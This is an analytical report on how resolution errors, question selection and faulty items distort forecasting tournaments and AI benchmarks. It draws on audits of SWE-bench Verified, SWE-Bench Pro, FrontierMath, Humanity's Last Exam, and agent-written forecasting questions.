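*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a flaw in RM-Bench that could have this effect. RM-Bench tests models that judge which of two answers is better, and some of its items pair a forcibly shortened answer with a detailed one that contains a deliberate error. The reference label marks the short answer as better, although the detailed one can be more useful despite its error. A model that simply favours short answers would score higher on these items. The same audit found that errors from older benchmarks, including the mathematics set GSM8K, had carried over into newer ones, sometimes across many variants of one problem. Averaging scores from several benchmarks doesn't remove an error they all share.

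An older study of image recognition suggests that small numbers of flaws often don't change rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. Correcting or removing the wrong labels in two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change the order of the models. However, larger models reproduced the systematic labelling errors more often than smaller ones, and the difference grew with the share of wrong labels. A larger model could therefore outscore a smaller one on a badly labelled test partly by making the same mistakes as the people who labelled it. The unchanged rankings are reassuring for a test with 3% errors, but they are little evidence that rankings would hold on a test with 30%.

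Resolution errors can be systematic too. If administrators miss a tenth of the events that happen and never record one that didn't, a question about an event with a true probability of 50% resolves Yes 45% of the time. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities then seems to overestimate, and one whose forecasts are always 90% of the true probability looks well calibrated.

Error rates may also differ between sites. An honest 2% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.029 on a site with 1% random errors and 0.066 on one with 5%, so the same forecaster would seem more than twice as bad on the second site. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) makes the general point that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee a correct ranking when noise levels differ between forecasts.

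Luck causes similar trouble when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with repeated flips of a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds toward heads or two-thirds toward tails. A forecaster who doesn't know which bias applies should say 50% every time, and expects a log score of −0.69 per flip. One who always gives heads a two-thirds chance expects −0.64 if the coin favors heads and −0.87 if it favors tails. This bet is worse on average, but in a long contest a forecaster who guessed the right bias will almost always beat one who said 50%. If a developer tests many models and reports the best one, that model may just have made a lucky bet on an election that affected dozens of questions. Administrators can do the same damage by applying one mistaken resolution to a whole group of related questions. Metaculus limits the problem by giving less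 weight to tournament questions that are strongly correlated with others.

### Scores near the ceiling

A few flawed items matter little when models fail half the benchmark, but they matter a great deal when models pass nearly all of it. If 5% of the items are impossible to pass, a model that passes 50% of the sound items fails 52.5% of the benchmark, and fewer than one in ten of those failures are due to flaws. A model that passes 98% of the sound items fails 6.9% of the benchmark, and nearly three-quarters of those failures are due to flaws.

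Suppose the model's successor passes 99% of the sound items, up from 98%, and so fails half as many. Its failure rate on the whole benchmark drops only from 6.9% to 5.95%, about a seventh. Someone who looked only at the overall scores would conclude that progress had slowed.

If models can pass some of the flawed items, their scores can keep rising after they pass all the sound ones. Once two models pass every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro, any difference between their scores comes from flawed tasks.

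Forecasting scores have a similar limit. If 5% of outcomes were recorded incorrectly, a clairvoyant who always answered 0% or 100% would get an average Brier score of 0.05 instead of zero, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Sound questions also give misleading scores if forecasters choose among them. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecaster who averages 0.16, or 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore skip questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. Any forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen that average whatever the outcome. Forecasters can thus improve their averages by avoiding the questions on which people most need help.

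Participants in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) report in *An IRT forecasting model* that almost 66% of possible forecaster-question pairs in the project's first three years had no forecast. They expect people to pick subjects they know or questions that look easy, which would inflate their apparent skill. But Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad forecasters do. Ignoring which questions each person answered therefore discards information about skill.

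Forecasters can also choose when to answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that both markets and language models generally became more accurate as the resolution date approached, so joining late makes the task easier. The tournament in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) dealt with this by giving latecomers the median score of the other forecasters in their group for each day they had missed. The organisers also rescaled each day's scores on each question to the same average and spread, so that easy questions gave no advantage.

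Metaculus scores forecasters relative to one another, adds up those scores, and counts an unanswered question as zero. This removes the reason to avoid hard questions but encourages forecasters to copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen show that under relative scoring, submitting the crowd's average forecast is at least as good as leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about the topic.

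Bo and colleagues use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. Their model estimates each forecaster's expertise and each question's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Questions that discriminate well count for more. Their estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than earlier Brier scores did. A wrong resolution can give a question negative discrimination, because it does the most harm to the scores of forecasters who were confidently right. The model doesn't allow negative discrimination, so it can at most give such a question almost no weight.

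AI systems rarely skip questions, but those released at different times face different sets. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. If models answered different questions, differences in their scores could easily be due more to the questions than to the models.

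The mix of questions can determine who wins even if everyone answers all of them. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but cuts the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster wins with the lower score, although someone who wanted warning of rare disasters would prefer the first.

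ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that compares language models with people, adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this penalizes bad scores less on hard questions and rewards good scores less on easy ones. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The adjustment is less certain when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the human superforecasters, a group chosen for their strong records, shared none, so the comparison depended entirely on models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

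### Questions that resolve in time

Researchers who want a quick result score only the questions that have resolved so far. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve Yes at any time but can resolve No only at the deadline, so if it has resolved by 2024, the answer must be Yes. The formula for cancelled questions also applies here, with the chance of resolving before the scoring date replacing the chance of not being cancelled.

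Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset for testing AI forecasters had resolved early in this way, and that a model could work out the answers to at least 10% in another from the scoring date. Suppose an honest forecaster would give these events a 20% chance. She scores 0.64 on each, while a model that infers the answer from the scoring date scores a perfect zero. Averaged over the first dataset, the model gains 0.038 × 0.64 = 0.024, more than the 0.015 gap Bosse and colleagues measured between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that any published result depends on this shortcut. They recommend using only questions for which an evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the scoring date.

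Testing models on future events prevents them from using that shortcut, but the first questions to resolve are still not a random sample. ForecastBench combines questions from prediction sites with questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices. In two ForecastBench rounds, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) obtained 200 outcomes from 200 market questions but 591 from 200 data questions, because each data question could resolve on several dates. ForecastBench gives the two types equal weight in its overall score, but a separate preliminary ranking uses only data questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster in that preliminary ranking. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of them ranked below the median superforecaster, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t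 Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had a commercial interest in pointing this out.

The superforecasters' own published score has also moved, although they made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the market questions that have resolved, their Brier score is 0.0173 better than that of the market price. ForecastBench converts that difference to a scale of 0 to 100:

Index = 100 × [1 − √(*C* − 0.0173)]

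Here *C* is the market's average Brier score on all resolved market questions, including those from later rounds that the superforecasters never saw. Dominus calculates that *C* rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August as the pool of resolved questions became harder. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6. The institute had concluded in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, and by August an AI system called Cassi had overtaken them on market questions with 76.6. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have put Cassi almost four points behind. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market price, which for the superforecasters was the same in both months.

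## Questions written and resolved by AI agents

It takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, and people need a long time to write and resolve that many. FutureSearch, which develops AI research and forecasting tools, gave both jobs to AI agents. Bosse and colleagues describe the system, which applies several tournament controls to an AI evaluation. Agents checked each draft question before any model forecast on it, other agents could annul questions, and a human expert audited a random sample of the outcomes.

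### From news articles to 1,499 questions

The agents started from 2,500 seeds, texts meant to suggest topics. About 2,000 were news articles, and 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. For each seed, an agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all. In earlier trials without web research, language models had produced plausible but useless questions, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026.

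A second agent turned each rough question into a full one. Its instructions resemble Metaculus's drafting rules and also suggest replacing a vague event with a measurable part of it. For example, a question could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether the two will go to war. The missile question is easier to resolve, but it would miss a war that began with a naval blockade.

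Separate agents then made three checks.

| Check | What the agent had to judge | Rating needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Would more research and better judgement improve the forecast? | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Would ten people who read the question and the source agree on the outcome? | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Can an AI agent find and open the source, and will it still exist at the deadline? | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |

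1,793 questions passed all three. Software grouped those with similar text, and an AI model removed the duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11% of the drafts. All of them had to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

Strict selection makes sense when drafts are easy to produce. *Curating the Future* found that training a model directly on questions generated from news made its forecasts worse, but that carefully selected questions were valuable for training.

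Bosse and colleagues also hired outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The raters accepted 75.2%, found 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but 75.2% of 149 is 112, so 122 looks like a misprint.

### Three resolvers and a tiebreaker

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro model looked up the outcome of every question. Two had the same instructions and the third had different ones. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and a fourth agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided the outcome of those. Of those questions, Opus sided with the majority in 74% of the cases where two of the three agents had agreed. In total, the system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5.

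The human expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, which took an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate the full set would have taken about 325 hours. Besides the two wrong answers, the expert found three questions that needed annulling, and the system had annulled only one.

All three failed because data were missing. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. None failed because of ambiguous wording, so the check on ambiguity may have worked better than the check on sources, though there were only three cases.

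From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time (1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are higher than the 3% and 4% observed in the sample because the method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the sample, so 3 in 100 becomes 4 in 102.

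The paper's abstract claims that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous, based on the 3.9% figure, but the raters had rejected twice that percentage. Both rates could be right, because a badly defined question can still resolve cleanly. A question on whether Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy will meet is ambiguous if it doesn't say whether a video call counts, but it still clearly resolves to "no" if the two men have no contact at all. An annulment rate therefore tends to understate how many questions are badly worded.

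### The comparison with Metaculus

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% rate with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. In the abstract they say their system did better than Metaculus, but later they call the two rates comparable.

The interval for the agents' questions only just reaches 8%, and on the paper's statistical assumptions there is about a 97% chance that their true rate is below 8%. The paper gives no source, period or definition for the Metaculus figure, which weakens the comparison more than the small sample does. If the 8% includes conditional pairs, Metaculus planned some of those annulments from the start. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which gives sources time to disappear, whereas the agents' questions covered less than three months. The agents also discarded any question they doubted they could resolve, however important it was.

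Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting systems is a closer match because its questions also resolved within a few months. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9.2%), according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 9.2% and the expert's 3 in 100 about one time in twenty. However, 44% of the tournament's questions asked for a number or a choice among several options, and these can go wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no question. So AI agents can probably write short-term yes-or-no questions that resolve at least as reliably as Metaculus's. No comparable evidence exists for questions that stay open for years.

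### Why the resolver made mistakes

The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. Opus, which received only the disputed cases, made all five annulments. If 3% of the whole set needed annulling, as in the expert's sample, the system should have annulled about 45.

Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow that source. The instructions probably contributed too. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the agent must resolve the question "to YES or NO", even if it suspects the question has no answer. Annulment appears only in the instructions to defend the answer against objections and to list possible weaknesses. Evaluators could fix this by offering "annul" as a third answer.

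The agents also made the same mistakes as each other. If three agents each made errors 3% of the time, independently, they would disagree on about 8.7% of the questions, as the Gemini agents did, but all three would be wrong together on only about one question in 37,000. In practice, the Gemini agents all failed on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. Answering it required searching a database, and they seem to have relied on ordinary web searches. A tiebreaker can't correct these shared mistakes, because it is used only when the agents disagree.

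More varied agents would expose more of these errors. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while the third, which had different instructions, disagreed with each of them on at least 100. Using a different company's model in the first round would probably reveal more doubtful cases than changing the instructions did.

Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the study, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Gemini misread a question in the same way when it forecast and when it resolved, the mistake would have improved its score. This is unlikely to explain its whole lead, because with 4% of outcomes wrong, Gemini's Brier score on those questions would have had to be better than GPT-5's by an average of about 0.38. Still, evaluators would do better to use a resolver that isn't also a competitor.

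Many of the errors arose because it is hard to show that something did not happen. About 71% of the questions resolved No. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so the absence of news reports is enough to resolve that question No. More evidence is needed on whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing for the East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable, because newspapers might not report it. Most current agents also struggle with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents. When an agent resolves a question No because it failed to find the event, any mistake is a wrong No, which favours forecasters who give low probabilities.

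One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between two dates. Gemini saw a "last updated" date within that period on the current page and resolved the question. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that the current page could not resolve the question or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

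Metaculus's policy is to annul questions that have no clear way to resolve No. FutureSearch's resolvability checklist covered whether a source would exist and whether an agent could open it, but had no separate item on whether the source could confirm a No. With such an item, FutureSearch might have removed the cable question before any model forecast on it.

### ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments

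Other AI forecasting benchmarks divide the work differently. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 1,000 questions that software generates and regularly updates. Metaculus runs a large tournament for bots three times a year, and a smaller, fully automated one, MiniBench, every two weeks.

| Question set | Who writes the questions | Who decides the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
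| FutureSearch | AI agents | AI agents |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Users or staff of prediction sites | The original site |
| ForecastBench, data questions | Software | Software, from the same databases |
| Metaculus seasonal tournament | Metaculus's writers, and authors of questions on its main site | Metaculus's staff |
| Metaculus MiniBench | Software | Software |

The research organisation Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench collects new questions and outcomes every night. The market questions come from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, so ForecastBench inherits their wording and mistakes. If UMA voters settled a Polymarket dispute wrongly, for example, the error would carry over into the AI systems' scores. If a site cancelled a question, ForecastBench would have no outcome to import. The data questions come from databases such as FRED, which holds economic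 statistics, and ACLED, which records armed conflict. These questions need little interpretation and are most likely to fail when a publisher delays, revises or discontinues a series.

In the seasonal tournaments, Metaculus's staff have the final say on resolutions, and annulled or ambiguous questions don't count. Under the competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), prizes normally stand even if the staff correct a resolution after announcing the winners. This gives entrants certainty, but it also lets them keep prizes that their bots won through an error.

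Most questions in the spring tournament were open for only 90 minutes, which left little time for anyone to report a fault. Metaculus also gave 100 of the 327 questions to ten professional forecasters, who had three days for each. Only one of those 100 was dropped because of a problem with its resolution, compared with 29 of the other 227. Metaculus chose the 100 largely at random, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

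Metaculus doesn't explain the gap. The professionals could comment on the questions, and the bots answered only in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so the staff may have had time to correct faults before any bot saw the questions. The staff may also have quietly replaced doubtful questions in the professionals' set. If the comments explain the gap, a few expert readers can prevent most annulments.

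The spring tournament also had a fault in question format that checking the wording would not have caught. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus had set the question up to also accept fractions. Some bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of aircraft deliveries. Human forecasters, who set their probabilities by clicking on a screen, couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a whole-number format when it discovered the problem.

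MiniBench has about 60 questions in each round. When it began, Metaculus planned to draw them from public data such as economic statistics, share prices and Google search trends, and to add questions written by language models later. Metaculus' *MiniBench* acknowledges that the speed somewhat reduces question quality, and Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of the main tournament. Bot makers can test a new version on MiniBench within two weeks, and a few bad questions do little harm because the prize pool is only $1,000.

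### Variety or reliability

Bosse and colleagues argue that questions from recurring data sources tend to be either trivial or highly correlated. Their own questions cover court cases, sanctions, storms, elections and space launches. To check how varied these were, they had an AI model compare 180 random pairs of questions, each pair on the same general topic. It judged 70% of the pairs completely different and 2% quite similar, and found no duplicates.

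Checking random pairs is a weak test for near-duplicates, though. The space topic has 58 questions, or 1,653 possible pairs. Even if every question had one near-duplicate, a random sample of 15 pairs would have only a 23% chance of including any of the 29 near-duplicate pairs. Two of the five space questions printed in the paper concern the same launch. One asks whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will fly a second orbital mission, and the other asks whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE probes, which were the payload on that mission.

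Correlation between questions can reduce the information a benchmark provides more than resolution errors do. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 data questions in 50 groups of 20, and the gap between two models' scores has a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same group. The benchmark then provides only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149 independent questions. With 1,000 independent questions and 5% random resolution errors, it would provide as much as roughly 640 error-free ones. Agent-written questions are somewhat correlated too, so their advantage over data questions would be smaller than this.

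For ranking models, then, a varied set of questions is probably worth a few wrong outcomes, as long as the errors don't favour one model. Data questions are better for testing whether events that a model gives a 2% chance happen 2% of the time, because even a small share of wrong outcomes would distort the result. Official statistics can also fail, as they did for the question affected by the government shutdown.

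Bosse and colleagues also tested whether more skilled forecasters score better on their questions. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same company, which would be unlikely if most outcomes were noise. In a second experiment, an agent split each of 500 questions into smaller ones. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They take this as evidence that extra effort improves forecasts on these questions, but the entire gain came from better calibration. Refinement worsened, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

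Some of the questions were also about whether a government or other large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always No. A model that learned this pattern could forecast such questions well without knowing anything about the plans, so evaluators who reuse the method should limit how many of these questions they include.

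## What audits of AI benchmarks found

Metaculus annulled about 9% of the questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. Audits of four well-known AI benchmarks found faults in a larger share of items, from at least 16% in one coding benchmark to 42% in a mathematics benchmark. The auditors used different methods to select items, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### SWE-bench Verified

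SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns old bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects into test items. An AI system's repair has to pass hidden tests that failed on the old code, as well as hidden tests that check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, and this caused many of the benchmark's later problems.

In 2024 three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released 500 "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators" (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). By early 2026 progress on this set had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

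OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a problem whose tests reject correct repairs is very likely to be among those a model often fails. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The minimum rate for the whole set is 82/500, or 16.4%, which assumes all of those are sound. The true rate of tests that reject correct repairs may be close to that minimum, since o3 consistently passed the unaudited problems, though perhaps some of them from memory. The audit gives almost no information about tests that accept wrong repairs, because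 those faults occur in problems that models pass.

In 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests required details of the original repair. One of these problems began with a user's complaint that the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, ignored type hints. These are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String", which a programmer could do in many ways. The original developer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, and the hidden tests start by importing it. If a repair has no function with that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams, so the repair fails even if it draws every diagram correctly.

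In another 26 problems, the tests checked features that the instructions hadn't requested. For example, a developer working on the mathematics library sympy fixed three reported bugs in one function at once, and the tests covered all three. The problem included only the report about a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 problems had assorted faults.

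If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the maximum score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

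OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, over 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some items. The models may therefore have remembered details that the instructions left out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

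OpenAI retracted that recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months later, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code to separate details a good programmer could infer from those nobody could, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and original repair before looking at the filter's analysis.

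The agents counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers found several faults in a single task more often than the agents did.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

- Overly strict tests demand a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention, as in the pylint problem.
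- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, as in the sympy problem.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two (The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

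The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low. *TestJack* (2026) took repairs that had passed and looked for another test that each repair failed but that the task required it to pass.

| Benchmark | Passing repairs checked | Repairs refuted | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
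|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The 29% is a share of repairs, not of tasks, but it is still hard to reconcile with a fault that affects only 4–9% of tasks. OpenAI counted a task as having low coverage only if the filter had flagged it and low coverage was the main complaint.

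OpenAI blames many of the faults on the source of the tasks. Developers wrote the bug reports and tests while collaborating on software, often after long discussion, and these don't always form a self-contained exercise. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That should remove requirements left over from old repairs, but tests may still be incomplete. The benchmarks SWE-Marathon and DeepSWE, which have graders written from scratch, had the highest refutation rates in *TestJack*, at 53.6% and 43.5%.

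### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI. The answers are often large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so models can rarely guess them.

Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in its FrontierMath benchmark rose sharply over 19 months. At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A year later, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI gave the original estimate as 7%, said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*).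 The figure was 42% in June, after a human review.

The first sample was random, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the low estimate. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". A mathematician who follows an author's solution can easily accept a small mistake, and solving the problem from scratch might take days.

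According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. It removed only 5 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, but 7 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. Errors were about equally common in the easier tiers (43%) and Tier 4 (38%), so Epoch removed a larger share of Tier 4 because it could repair a smaller share of the faulty problems there.

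Scores went up for every model, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

The corrections also undermine an earlier conclusion about the limits of AI. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in the easier tiers. The models solved 165 of them, or 57%, at least once. Epoch estimated that further runs would bring the total to at most 70%, allowed another 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. GPT-5 attempted ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none of them.

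A wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern, because a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong on every attempt. If the private problems had the same error rate as the whole group, about 124 of the 290 were faulty, close to the 125 that had gone unsolved. The two sets may not be identical, since models may have passed some faulty problems and failed some sound ones, but errors probably account for much of the 20% that seemed too hard.

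### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was checked twice before the largest audit. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created it, paid outsiders to report errors, removed the questions that were correctly flagged, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025 (Scale Labs). That summer FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were misleading or contradicted by published research. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully (The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

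The benchmark's creators answered that experts often disagree on hard questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that they put the disagreement rate on a health-focused subset at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The error rate for such questions therefore depends partly on how many experts have to object, much as a Polymarket dispute depends on the 65% threshold. But expert disagreement is a weak defence of an item, because it is also a reason to doubt that the item has a single defensible answer.

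Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 items. In the first stage, outside experts reviewed each item and several AI models tried to solve it eight times. Internal experts then accepted 668 items unchanged. In the second stage, two teams independently proposed repairs that kept each item's original purpose. The internal experts chose or combined these repairs to produce 1,143 revised items, but could not settle the other 689.

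Many of the revisions behind the 73% figure affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the share of items with a revised problem or answer is smaller. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that share. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on those items and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other items did not change, the revised items made up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 24–29% for the other models.

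Some corrections also chose one interpretation of a question over another. One item concerned speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models in which a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals the target would accept if both were the same model. The reference answer was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real machines, so the item would be clearer if it specified whether the question was about theory or practice.

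The type of fault varied by subject. Among the mathematics items that failed the first stage, more than 92% had valid problem statements, but 37% had wrong answers, which an expert can correct. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers marked most items "uncertain" rather than wrong. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so the "uncertain" labels partly reflect which experts were available.

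The table gives each model's accuracy on the text-only items, before and after the revisions.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Repaired items, original | Repaired items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
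| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The revisions broke one tie but otherwise left the overall order unchanged. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The faulty items had favoured Gemini, whose overall lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals did.

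A later audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), found a much larger effect in physics. Experts regraded the answers of two newer models. After correction, the average on the benchmark's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 47.0% to 75.7% for Claude Fable 5. Faulty items lower the scores of stronger models more, because those models pass more of the sound items. On three other physics benchmarks, made from public sources, the auditors blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of the 152 cases they examined, and the model in four. On the two that use rule-based graders, the grader was usually at fault.

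### How the faults compare with grounds for annulment

Faults can also come from the environment in which a task runs. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that found memory or disk limits on some tasks interfered with the reference solution or with agents' attempts.

Most of these faults resemble a problem that tournament organisers have had to deal with.

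| Fault in an AI evaluation | Example | Closest problem in a tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The function name in the pylint problem | A condition added after people have forecast, as in the Strategy market |
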